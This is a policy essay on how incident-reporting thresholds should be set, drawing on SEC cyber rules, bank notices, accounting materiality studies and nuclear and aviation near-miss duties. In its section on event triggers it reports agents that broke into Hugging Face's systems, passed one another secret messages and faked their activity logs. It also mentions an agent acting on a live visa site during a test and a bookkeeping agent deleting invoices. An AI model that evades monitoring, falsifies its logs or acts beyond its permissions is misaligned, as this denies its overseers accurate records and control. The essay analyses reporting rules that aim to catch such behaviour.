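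A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, not of discovering it. It may not delay that decision unreasonably, but a slow decision can postpone the deadline indefinitely, at least until the SEC objects. Among companies that filed, the law firm Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) found a median of 4.5 business days between detection and disclosure, and an average of 7.9. That is fast, but the figures leave out every company that decided its incident was immaterial or never reached a decision.

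By February 2025, only 26 companies had filed under Item 1.05, which covers material incidents. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) called this far fewer than might have been expected, given the growth in ransomware and other attacks, and found that the filings gave little more than the minimum detail. Seven companies identified a material impact in their first filing and two more did so in later amendments, but the other 17 never did.

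In July 2024, AT&T disclosed that hackers had stolen records of calls and text messages for nearly all of its customers. It filed the disclosure under Item 1.05, which the SEC created for material cybersecurity incidents, but said it had not yet determined whether the theft was reasonably likely to have a material impact on its finances. The SEC's staff asked why it had then used that item, and rejected AT&T's position that an incident could be material without having any material impact to describe.

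Under this rule, an incident's significance depends only on how much it matters to the company's owners. AT&T could therefore reasonably doubt that the theft of nearly every customer's records would qualify, although almost anyone except an investor would consider it significant. A significance test is only as good as its choice of whose interests count, so an AI law that borrowed the word "material" without specifying to whom an incident must matter might also adopt the investor's standard.

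The SEC's staff had already tried to stop such filings. In a statement on 21 May 2024, they asked companies to use Item 8.01, a voluntary section of the same form, for incidents that were immaterial or not yet assessed. They also reminded companies to consider harm to reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and possible lawsuits. Within about two months, the staff had sent fourteen letters to companies.

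The statement immediately changed how companies labelled incidents far more than it changed how many they disclosed. By Debevoise's count, 17 companies had filed under Item 1.05 before the statement, and nine did so in the rest of 2024. Filings about cyber incidents under Item 8.01 rose from six to 28. The two items together account for 23 disclosures in about five months before the statement and 37 in about seven months after it, or roughly five a month in both periods.

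The shift continued. By May 2026, Debevoise had counted 29 companies under the mandatory Item 1.05 and 50 under the voluntary Item 8.01, according to the compliance website ComplianceHub (2026). If these figures follow the same method as the earlier ones, only three more companies used Item 1.05 in fifteen months. ComplianceHub adds that few of the voluntary disclosures led to a finding that the incident was material. Those incidents may have been minor, or companies may have been lenient in judging them. Outsiders can't tell which, because a company that decides an incident is immaterial doesn't have to publish its reasons.

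Enforcement has done little to settle the question. ComplianceHub knew of no SEC case over a late or inadequate filing under Item 1.05, though the SEC has punished companies for what they said about earlier incidents. Flagstar, a bank, disclosed a cyberattack in January 2021 and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' information. It had learned the day before that the attackers had taken names, Social Security numbers and account balances. Flagstar paid $3.5 million in December 2024 without admitting or denying the findings.

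The most useful part of that case for AI companies is the SEC's finding that Flagstar's procedures gave no guidance on which factors to consider in judging materiality, which executives were responsible for the judgement, or how to record it. A company can settle all three before any incident occurs. The SEC has less power over security itself. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of its case against the software company SolarWinds, including the claim that weak cybersecurity broke the rules on accounting controls.

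The SEC's rule may not last. Two commissioners voted against it in 2023, and in April 2026 five trade associations for banks and securities firms asked the agency to rescind it. They argue in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) that older rules and voluntary disclosure under Item 8.01 deal adequately with material incidents. They object to a separate duty with its own deadline, and do not ask for a numerical threshold instead. Item 1.05 was still in use in June 2026, when River Financial filed under it. The company later amended its filing three times, according to the guide *Cybersecurity Incidents*.

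### Telling the bank regulator instead

American banks have a second duty with a qualitative trigger. In November 2021 the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC) adopted a rule on computer-security incidents, which banks had to follow from May 2022. A bank must notify its regulator of an incident that has materially disrupted its operations or its services to customers, or is reasonably likely to. It must also report an incident that threatens a line of business whose failure would cost it material revenue, or that could endanger the country's financial stability.

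The bank must give notice within 36 hours of determining that such an incident has occurred. A phone call or an email is enough, and the rule does not prescribe a form. Banks can meet this deadline because the notice contains so little. Under Item 1.05, by contrast, a company has to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and impact to the whole market.

Before adopting the rule, the regulators narrowed its trigger from incidents that "could" cause material disruption to those "reasonably likely to" cause it. They also gave examples of what counts, including ransomware that encrypts a bank's core systems and an attack that keeps customers out of their accounts for more than four hours. The threshold is partly numerical for companies that supply banks with computer services, which must warn their client banks when an incident materially disrupts a service, or probably will, for four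 hours or more.

The banking rule is a better model for AI incidents than the SEC's rule. Banks report to a supervisor who can act on a warning, and reporting early doesn't put their share price at risk. But because the notices are confidential, outsiders can't check whether banks interpret "materially" the same way.

### Would two companies reach the same answer?

The main objection to judging each incident by its significance is that two developers may judge the same incident differently. The best evidence on this comes from accounting, because auditors set a numerical threshold for materiality at the start of every audit.

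*Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) uses materiality figures obtained from the regulator that inspects American auditors. The data cover 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 companies between 2005 and 2015, all by the eight largest accounting firms. The figures varied widely around the traditional 5% of pre-tax income. At first sight, this looks like the inconsistency critics expect.

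However, the size of a company's income, revenues and assets explained about 90% of the variation in dollar amounts. Auditors gave these measures different weights depending on circumstances such as how well the company was doing, so they were neither picking figures at random nor simply applying 5%.

The 90% figure does not show that two auditors would set similar thresholds for the same company. Large companies can be a thousand times the size of small ones, and every auditor sets a higher threshold for the large ones. A formula based on size would therefore explain most of the variation even if two auditors of the same company often differed by a factor of two. If one chose $5 million and the other $10 million, only the first would consider a $7 million error material. Choudhary and colleagues could not observe such differences directly, because each company had only one auditor at a time.

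Auditors who set a figure near the high end of the normal range worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, clients more often had to restate their accounts later. The regulator chose the audits for inspection because they looked risky, so the pattern may be weaker among ordinary audits.

Messier and Schmidt (2018) asked auditors what they would do about the same misstatements, on which a bonus depended, under different circumstances. When the client applied no pressure, experienced auditors were more likely than others to insist on a full correction, but under pressure they were more likely to let the errors stand. So experience did not make the judgements steadier. This is a warning for AI companies, because the people who decide whether to report an incident are employees of the company that would have to report it, whereas auditors are outsiders.

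Managers' written explanations provide a third kind of evidence. When a company corrects an error that it considers immaterial, the SEC sometimes asks for its reasoning. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied 108 such exchanges about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. In half of them, the company admitted that the error had distorted one period's earnings by at least 23.7%, nearly five times the old rule of thumb. Many companies explained that earnings in that period were unusually low. This was often true, but Acito and colleagues found 17% to 26% of these explanations suspect.

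Companies also used SAB 99's list unevenly. They mentioned all nine factors in only 52% of their explanations. In about 40%, they acknowledged that at least one factor suggested the error was material but still concluded that it was immaterial. The two-step rule for AI would prevent this, because one factor would be enough to require a report. Much of the inconsistency in accounting comes from weighing the factors against one another, so a rule that removes the weighing should be more predictable, though it would also lead to more reports.

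Some inconsistency would remain, because people would still disagree about whether a factor was present. Companies may also not use the discretion a qualitative test gives them. Research published by Australia's accounting standard-setter, the AASB, found that companies and auditors apply materiality largely mechanically, by percentage, decades after it entered the standards. An AI company told to report "significant" incidents may likewise apply its own numerical threshold, which the public couldn't see.

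### Making judgements more alike

Supporters of qualitative thresholds have four remedies for inconsistency, and the record in finance gives some idea of how well each works.

Guidance works quickly. Within months of the SEC's statement of May 2024, companies moved their filings to the other item, without a rule change or a single fine. But that statement covered which item to use, which is easy to explain. It is harder to write a page of guidance that an engineer can use to decide whether an agent's behaviour was unexpected.

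Worked examples help more with such questions. A regulator could publish its decisions on a dozen short cases, including the faked screenshot, the posts on the German wiki and the visa applications, and explain which fact decided each one. It could also ask staff at several companies to judge the same new cases separately, then calculate how far they agree beyond chance. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar exercise, in which researchers compared an AI system's classifications of ten reports from the AI Incident Database with the consensus of human experts. Ten cases are enough to find confusing definitions but too few to measure agreement reliably.

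Regulators could also require a company to record its reasons for not reporting an incident. These records can get long. When the SEC asked the food company Sara Lee about errors that had lowered its 2009 income by $12 million, the company's answer ran to 13 pages. An AI company with hundreds of minor incidents a month could not write that much about each one, but it could mark each of five factors as present or absent and add a sentence of explanation. The form should require an answer on every factor. Acito and colleagues found that the SEC was more likely to challenge companies that admitted a factor was present, which gives companies a reason to leave factors out if they can.

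Written reasons are of little use unless somebody reads them. The SEC asked for an explanation in only 4.2% of the 2,748 cases in which companies corrected errors they called immaterial, and it challenged about 16% of the answers, so it objected to roughly one error in 150. The share it asked about fell from 8.2% in 2009 to 1.6% in 2015. The SEC sensibly asked more often about large errors and cases with several errors at once, but a manager with a doubtful case of ordinary size was unlikely to be challenged.

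An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise, so it could examine a random sample of the incidents that each one decided not to report. Suppose a developer records 200 such incidents in a year and should have reported 10 of them. If the regulator examines 20 at random, it has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the 10. If it examines 50, the chance is about 95%. The regulator can sample only recorded incidents, so developers would also have to log every incident they consider and face a penalty for leaving one out.

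## How low the bar should be: near misses, event triggers and the volume of reports

A regulator who samples a developer's log will learn about any single event in it late, or never. That is acceptable for most minor incidents, but less acceptable for the theft of a model's weights or for an agent that escapes from a test without doing damage. Current laws mostly don't require companies to report such events until they cause harm. GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, wants companies to report them anyway. The Frontier Model Forum would keep the legal duty narrow and let companies share most warning signs voluntarily. The two disagree mainly about whether a regulator who receives many more reports will learn more or will miss the ones that matter.

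### Reports without harm

GovAI's brief of September 2026 points out that the public heard about that year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that agents had broken into. Legal reporting duties had not brought them to light. The brief makes seven recommendations, and two of them would widen the duty itself:

- Companies would have to report near misses.
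- The duty would cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

The other five would make each report more useful. GovAI wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which data developers must keep. It also wants trial protections for companies that report early, and plans to fix each failure, with lessons shared across the industry. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into five days before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible, so a reporting duty that falls only on developers may start late unless somebody can trace the agent.

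A law could cover incidents in testing but only if they cause harm, or cover near misses but only with released products. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the second kind of law. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens a claim would then count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

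Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a cyber expert to attack critical infrastructure, then discovers that the model is coaching such a user step by step through an attack on an electricity substation. The developer has to report this even if no power is lost, because its claim was false. Ortega prefers this test to the OECD's, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" harm. An incident team can look up what the company claimed, even if it has no water engineer on call to judge what could plausibly happen to a water treatment plant.

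The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Ortega acknowledges. A developer could reduce its reporting by claiming as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But deciding whether an event weakens a broad claim takes more judgement. Ortega also leaves open how much evidence is enough, and read literally, "weakens" would cover almost every successful way of getting round a safeguard. A developer could reduce both problems by listing in advance, under each claim, the observations that would count against it. The proposal also applies only after public release, so it would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. Ortega notes, however, that developers could write their cases earlier.

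A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would require even earlier reports. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), frontier developers would have to report their models' dangerous capabilities, which they may discover in testing before any incident happens.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting rules should cover more companies. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting along the whole supply chain. They would decide which systems to cover based on their autonomy, where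 people deploy them and what tools they can use, rather than the computing power used to train them.

This would add far more reports than a near-miss duty confined to frontier developers. There are perhaps a dozen such developers, but by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. If 100,000 businesses each filed one report a year, an agency would receive about 274 a day. A legislature could reasonably set a low bar for frontier developers and a higher one for everyone else.

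### Smallpox, reactors and engine fires

Several older laws already require reports of events that hurt nobody. The best-known list is in the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. Governments must always notify the WHO of a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype. For other diseases, such as cholera and yellow fever, and for events of unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

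1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO. The government has 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to send the notice. The short list saves time with the worst diseases, because a laboratory can confirm smallpox without anyone predicting how far it will spread. The questions cover diseases that nobody anticipated when the list was written.

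American nuclear regulation relies more on event triggers. As Ortega describes, an operator must report when certain safety systems, such as emergency core cooling, start up, and when an event could have disabled a backup system, even if the plant never needed it. In 2024 one operator reported that a secondary containment, a structure that helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested that a meltdown was coming.

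Such reports make sense because a plant has several barriers against disaster. Suppose a release of radiation requires three independent barriers to fail, each with a 1% chance. The chance that all three fail is one in a million (0.01³). If one is already broken, the chance rises to one in 10,000. The risk is now a hundred times greater, but a threshold based on harm would not require a report because nobody has been harmed.

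Laboratories that modify organisms must tell the National Institutes of Health when one escapes containment, for instance in a spill, even if it was never close to making anyone ill. Airlines must report a fire in flight, a crew member too ill to work, or an engine that throws out debris other than through the exhaust. All these triggers are events that staff can recognise immediately. A general duty to report "near misses" is harder to apply, because somebody has to imagine what might have happened.

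The precedents only partly support event triggers for AI. Nuclear engineers have decades of evidence about which failures lead to which accidents, while AI developers are still finding out. The nuclear regulator also has the staff to act on the reports it receives. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, it placed at least two inspectors at every plant.

### A trigger for stolen weights and escaped agents

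In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado list three kinds of event that call for an immediate alert: an AI system's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, contains some usable wording for loss of control. Its definition of a control incident covers an operator's limits whether they are "explicit or implicit". Without the word "implicit", an operator who never wrote down that agents must leave strangers' websites alone could argue that the agents broke no rule.

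With some of this wording, a binding trigger might read as follows:

> A developer must notify the authority within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that theft or loss of control has occurred, whether or not anyone was harmed, and whether the model was in training, testing, internal use or public use. (a) **Theft** means that a person or AI agent has, without authorisation, copied a covered model's weights or obtained the access needed to copy them. (b) **Loss of control** means that an AI agent has, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, entered an outside system it had no permission to use, copied itself to a place its operator did not approve, disabled or falsified the monitoring of its actions, or continued after an operator tried to stop it.

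The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" starts the deadline before an investigation ends. "Obtained the access needed" covers an intruder who had full access to the server for a weekend and may or may not have taken anything. Victims often never establish more than that. If developers had to prove that the intruder had copied the file, those with poor logs could avoid reporting.

The Hugging Face breach would be reportable because the agents entered another company's systems. According to Mission Local, an independent METR report found that the agents also left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. The faked logs would be a separate ground for reporting, so OpenAI would have had to report them even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

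The visa applications in Anthropic's test would also be reportable if the test's limits excluded the live State Department site. The bookkeeping agent's deletion of invoices would not be reportable, because the agent had permission to be in its clients' accounts. Only a threshold based on harm would cover that incident, so an event trigger can supplement such a threshold but not replace it.

An event trigger would be hardest to apply to trivial cases. A coding agent that calls a public website not on its permitted list has arguably entered an outside system without permission, and at a large developer this may happen many times a day. The federal definition excludes such cases with the word "significant", but deciding what is significant requires the judgement that a trigger is supposed to avoid. A regulator could instead publish a list of routine events that developers may count and report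 together, and add to it as reports arrive. The list could also include attempts that a safeguard blocked.

### The narrow duty

The Frontier Model Forum begins its case by distinguishing three activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings among developers, researchers and governments that depends on trust. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is containing the damage. The Forum thinks lawmakers who confuse the three will build systems too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight.

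The paper accepts that near misses and other precursors can matter for safety but opposes making them legally reportable. It argues that if companies had to report every worrying signal, the volume would hide the serious ones, and that companies would interpret a vague definition differently, so their reports couldn't be compared. It recommends definitions that are specific enough to apply consistently, tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and written with advice from the companies that must follow them.

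The Forum also warns that a broad reporting duty could reduce voluntary sharing. Suppose an engineer at one developer finds a new way to get round safeguards and wants to warn a rival. If describing it to other developers might count as admitting a reportable incident, the company's lawyers will want to read the message first, and it may never be sent. A law could prevent this by stating that sharing information does not itself create a duty to report.

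The Forum already has a channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its members signed an agreement to share this information in March 2025, and it has piloted the exchange among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It reports that the first year led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member firms, though its brief gives no examples or counts. The Forum is still exploring sharing with governments. For now, the channel helps developers fix their models, but regulators do not learn from it how often those models fail, and developers outside the group get no warning.

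The precedents do not clearly support either side. Wei and Heim find that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and that experts agree companies should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. But the nuclear, laboratory and aviation triggers are specific, consistent and mandatory, even though they apply when no harm has occurred, and they meet most of the Forum's requirements for a good definition. The Forum's argument is therefore stronger against an open-ended duty to report near misses than against a short list of reportable events.

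### Informed or buried

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as numerous as harmful events. If AI followed the same pattern, a regulator that now learns of 20 harmful incidents a year might also receive up to 6,000 near-miss reports.

Whether a lower bar would help depends on how well the regulator can sort the reports. Suppose an office has the staff to study 1,000 reports a year. It now gets exactly 1,000 and finds all 10 that contain a vital warning. Lowering the bar brings the total to 5,000 reports, 14 of which contain a vital warning. If staff pick 1,000 at random, they will find about three of the 14. If they can sort the reports well enough that 12 of the 14 are among the 1,000 they study, they will find two more than before. They break even at 10 of the 14, or about 71%.

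Extra reports can therefore lower the chance that each of the others leads to useful action, which is *p* in the rule that a report is worth requiring when *p* × *H* > *c*. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) presents an economic model of this effect in money-laundering enforcement. American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering. They can be fined, in some cases tens of millions of dollars, for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but they are not fined for reporting an innocent customer.

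In the model, a bank that monitors a transaction gets an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. Take 10,000 transactions, 100 of them criminal, and a signal that is right 90% of the time (these figures are invented):

| Signal | Criminal | Innocent | Share that is criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Not suspicious | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11% |

If the bank reports only the suspicious transactions, the government receives 1,080 reports, and each reported transaction is about eight times as likely to be criminal as an average one. If the bank reports every transaction, each has only the average 1% chance of being criminal.

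The fine determines which of these the bank does. Let *F* be the fine, *c* the cost of filing a report, *q* the chance that the transaction is criminal, and *I* the chance that the government discovers an unreported crime. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, the bank files whenever

*q* × *I* × *F* > *c*

Suppose a report costs a bank $50 and the government discovers 5% of unreported crimes. The bank expects to save money by reporting a suspicious transaction if the fine for failing to report a crime exceeds $12,000, and by reporting one that does not look suspicious if the fine exceeds $892,000. Between those figures, its reports are informative because it reports only suspicious transactions. If the fine is $1 million, the bank reports every customer to protect itself.

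Takáts proves that the government then successfully prosecutes no more laundering than if banks reported nothing, and the reporting adds costs for everybody. He recommends lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report, because every report makes the others less useful. The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government will investigate a more harmful crime harder, so *I* rises and the same fine gives banks a stronger incentive to report. Legislators therefore make the problem worse if they raise the fine after a scandal.

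The result depends on assumptions that fit AI incidents only partly. In the model, the government decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed a report, but an AI developer can also describe what happened, rate its severity and attach logs. Takáts also treats the bank as an honest informant about its customers, whereas an AI developer reports on itself, so embarrassment and fear of lawsuits discourage it from reporting.

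The early European cases suggest under-reporting more than over-reporting. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not formally report the RubyGems incident of May 2026 and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. But both events happened before the Commission gained its power to fine in August, so they cannot show how developers will behave when they risk a large fine.

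In the model, companies file defensively when fines are heavy and they are unsure whether they must report a case. Both conditions can exist even when the threshold is high. A clear trigger for events that cause no harm could produce fewer pointless reports than a rule that covers "serious" incidents and carries a fine of 3% of turnover, because a company that knows a rule does not apply has no reason to file.

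### Millions of bank reports

Banks file a large volume of reports. The US Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or about 12,600 a day. It also received more than 20 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, a purely numerical trigger. Clear rules reduce uncertainty about what to report, but they can still produce a large number of reports.

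Takáts finds the American record up to the mid-2000s consistent with the model. Fines and reports rose, estimates of the amount of laundering stayed stable, and prosecutions for it fell. Regulators complained of "defensive filing". This evidence is suggestive, but prosecutions also depend on prosecutors' priorities, which changed for many of them after September 2001.

Two studies of Italy support different conclusions. In 2009, Italy told banks to rely more on their own assessment of risk, partly to cut useless reports. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) uses data for 2009 to 2012 and concludes that false alarms probably increased while missed crimes decreased. It infers the fall in missed crimes from a theoretical model, since nobody can count the crimes that banks miss.

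Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used detailed records of inspections and of the number and quality of banks' reports to compare reporting before and after inspections, with other banks as a control. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, especially if the authority had followed up with some intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is the better test of whether pressure alone makes reports worse, because it tracks banks through a change in pressure and measures quality directly. Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed, since an earlier comparison cited by dalla Pellegrina and colleagues found that after similar reforms excessive reporting fell in the Netherlands and rose in the United States.

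How often anyone uses the reports is harder to establish. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. The institute's members would like to file fewer reports, and the figure leaves out cases in which investigators search the database without contacting the bank. Even so, 4% of 4.6 million reports would be 184,000 follow-ups a year, which suggests that the reports have some value.

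European data-protection law is a closer comparison for AI incident reporting, because companies report their own failures. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must notify the authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. An email sent to the wrong patient can be enough to require a notice. DLA Piper counted an average of 363 notices a day across Europe in the year to January 2025, or about 132,000 for the year.

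In November 2025 the European Commission proposed raising this threshold as part of a package to simplify digital law. Companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so. They must already tell the people affected about such breaches. At present, when a company reports a breach it considers less serious, the authority can disagree and order it to tell the people affected. Under the proposal, a company that underestimated the risk of a breach would tell neither the authority nor the people affected.

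Judging whether this is a good trade requires more than the number of notices. The saving is easy to estimate from the hours that companies spend on notices, but the loss depends on how often a minor notice led an authority to correct a company's assessment, warn other firms or find a pattern.

### Sorting the pile

Supporters of a low bar have several ways to keep the volume manageable. The most direct is triage, a quick first sorting of reports by urgency. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Italy's experience suggests that it can work. According to dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, reports piled up after the 2009 reform, and the Italian authority then considerably reduced the backlog by changing how it processed them.

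A regulator can also use the reporting form to have developers score the severity of their own incidents, then read the highest-scoring reports first and check a random sample of the rest. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses in advance, though the agencies list common severity scores as future work. AI systems can help read the reports, but people still have to make the follow-up calls, and the number of people who can do that is the main limit on how many reports a regulator can handle.

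Short first notices reduce the cost of each report. If a useful notice averts $2 million of harm and each notice costs $5,000, the duty breaks even when one notice in 400 is useful. If limiting the notice to ten facts cuts its total cost to $100, one in 20,000 is enough. But the regulator can't sort notices that say too little, so the form should at least ask what kind of event occurred, which safeguard failed and whether the event is still going on.

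For frequent minor events, a periodic summary can replace separate reports. Since 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed makers of many medical devices to use quarterly summaries to report malfunctions that injured nobody, while deaths and serious injuries still need individual reports. Summaries suit near misses well because much of the value of near-miss reports lies in the patterns across them. Hoefer observes that these reports can together show which safeguards catch failures, and which events look alarming in tests but rarely progress towards harm. A regulator could then stop requiring reports of events that rarely progress towards harm.

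These remedies fit together as different duties for different levels:

| Event | What the developer sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, loss of control, or a death | A short notice, then a full report | Within 24 hours, with later amendments |
| A near miss that exposes a fault other developers may share | A description of the fault and any repair | Within 15 days |
| Other near misses, and attempts that safeguards blocked | Counts by type, with a few examples | Every quarter |

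The middle level adapts a test from Gomez and Machado, who would issue an alert about a near miss if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that matters to other developers or countries. Under the table, most precursors would never become individual reports, which is a large concession to the Frontier Model Forum. The authority would still get information that a voluntary exchange among competitors does not give it.

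### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful figure would be the share of low-severity reports that led somebody to warn other developers, inspect a company, repair a safeguard or change a rule. NHTSA had roughly this information about minor crashes when it raised its threshold to $1,000. For AI, a regulator could collect it by requiring near-miss reports from the frontier developers for a trial period and recording what action, if any, followed each one.

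The regulator would have to record whether it would have learned the same thing without the report, because a report that only repeats public news adds nothing. If 40 reports that are unremarkable on their own together reveal a common fault, it would have to credit all of them, not just the last. Some benefits also take years to appear. According to Ortega, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 led to a research programme and then to new fire-safety rules in 1980, so a one-year trial would have recorded no change in the rules.

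About 1,200 near-miss reports would be enough for the trial. If each report costs $5,000 and a useful one averts $2 million of harm, reporting breaks even when 0.25% of reports are useful, or three in 1,200. At that rate, the chance of seeing no useful report among 1,200 would be only about 5%. A regulator who had studied that many, allowed time for slow results and found nothing to act on would therefore have good reason to raise the bar.

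## Whether companies game a threshold, and how to tell

The results of such a trial would mean little if developers had adjusted their reports to serve their own interests. A company can arrange the facts so that an incident falls below a numerical threshold. If the threshold is a word such as "serious", the company can call the incident unimportant without changing any facts.

The bookkeeping company in the earlier example, with $1.2 million in lost invoices, could avoid a $1 million threshold by opening 40 tickets, one per client, and treating each as a $30,000 incident. If the law covered only "significant" incidents, the company could open a single ticket and note that a data error at 40 small firms isn't significant. Accountants have dealt with both practices for decades, and researchers have tried to measure them.

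### Precise rules and vague ones

Under the old American lease accounting rules, a company had to record a rented machine and the matching debt in its accounts if the payments were worth at least 90% of the machine's value, or if the lease met one of several other tests. For a $10 million machine, the threshold was $9 million. Companies had a good reason to ask for a lease with payments worth $8.9 million, because it could keep the debt out of their accounts.

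Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms about clients who they believed had tried to manage their earnings. The auditors described 515 attempts and said whether they had made the client correct the accounts. Managers were more likely to try structuring transactions around a standard when it was precise, and auditors were less likely to undo those attempts. When a standard was imprecise, managers were more likely to try managing earnings without structuring transactions, and auditors were less likely to undo that.

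*Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses* (Yim, 2013) reports that the auditors required a correction in 44% of cases. In 21% they believed the client had shown that it followed the rules, and in 17% they lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong. In the other 18% they had various reasons for not requiring a correction, usually that the amount was immaterial. Companies can defend both kinds of threshold gaming, because a well-structured deal follows the rules by design and a vague standard makes it hard to prove anyone wrong.

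A legislature that replaces a numerical threshold with a qualitative one will therefore change how companies game it, but perhaps not how much. The evidence covers only the attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, and all of the auditors worked for one firm. They were also more likely to insist on corrections from small clients, so a regulator supervising a dozen very large AI developers may find it hard to insist on them.

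### Calling an error immaterial

Discretion is harder to study because an outsider rarely knows how a manager would have judged an error if nothing had been at stake. Comparing many companies that made the same mistake helps. Between late 2004 and mid-2006, more than 250 American companies found that they had accounted for their leases incorrectly. Each could issue a formal restatement, which the rules require for material errors, or make a much less visible "catch-up" adjustment to the current year's figures.

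Acito, Burks and Johnson (2009), in *Materiality Decisions and the Correction of Accounting Errors*, found that the size of an error and the qualitative factors in SAB 99 explained much of how companies chose to correct it. Other companies' earlier decisions also appeared to play a major role. Following other companies isn't gaming the threshold, but it can make a lenient reading standard practice. If the first three developers to consider California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" decide that their incidents don't meet it, the fourth can cite those decisions as precedent.

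If a company judges an error immaterial to earlier years, it can also correct the old figures in its next report without warning investors that the earlier accounts were unreliable. Accountants call this a revision, or a "little r" restatement. Formal restatements have fallen by more than 80% since 2005, according to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*. Better bookkeeping and lenient judgements of materiality may each explain some of the fall.

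Tan and Young (2015), in *An analysis of "little r" restatements*, found that companies that made revisions were more profitable and better governed than those that restated formally, and concluded that managers generally used revisions in good faith. Thompson (2017), in *Revisions versus Restatements*, examined the errors behind 2,476 corrections from 2004 to 2015, almost evenly split between revisions and formal restatements. Thompson checked each against criteria drawn mainly from SAB 99 and against common rules of thumb, such as 5% of pre-tax income. Of the formal restatements, 85% met at least one criterion, as expected, but so did 38% of the revisions.

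Under SAB 99, materiality is an overall judgement, so an error that meets one criterion is not necessarily material. The 38% are therefore doubtful cases rather than proven abuses. The share also changed as the work went on, and was 45% in Thompson's 2019 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?*, and 29% in the published article, *Reporting misstatements as revisions* (Thompson, 2023). A regulator that re-examines companies' judgements should expect its figures to depend on the criteria it chooses.

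Thompson's evidence about pay is more convincing. Some companies have clawback policies, under which managers may have to repay bonuses after a formal restatement but not after a revision. A pay contract does not change how serious an error is, so it should not affect whether the correction is labeled a restatement or a revision. In the published article, suspect revisions were 15% to 29% more likely when managers faced a clawback. The pattern was clearest when the company could reclaim pay without proving misconduct, and when the correction cut earlier profits significantly. The gap was much wider in the 2019 summary, where companies with clawbacks reported 70.1% of their material errors as revisions, against 26.8% at other companies. The published range is the safer figure because the 2019 one is a simple comparison of two groups that may differ in other ways.

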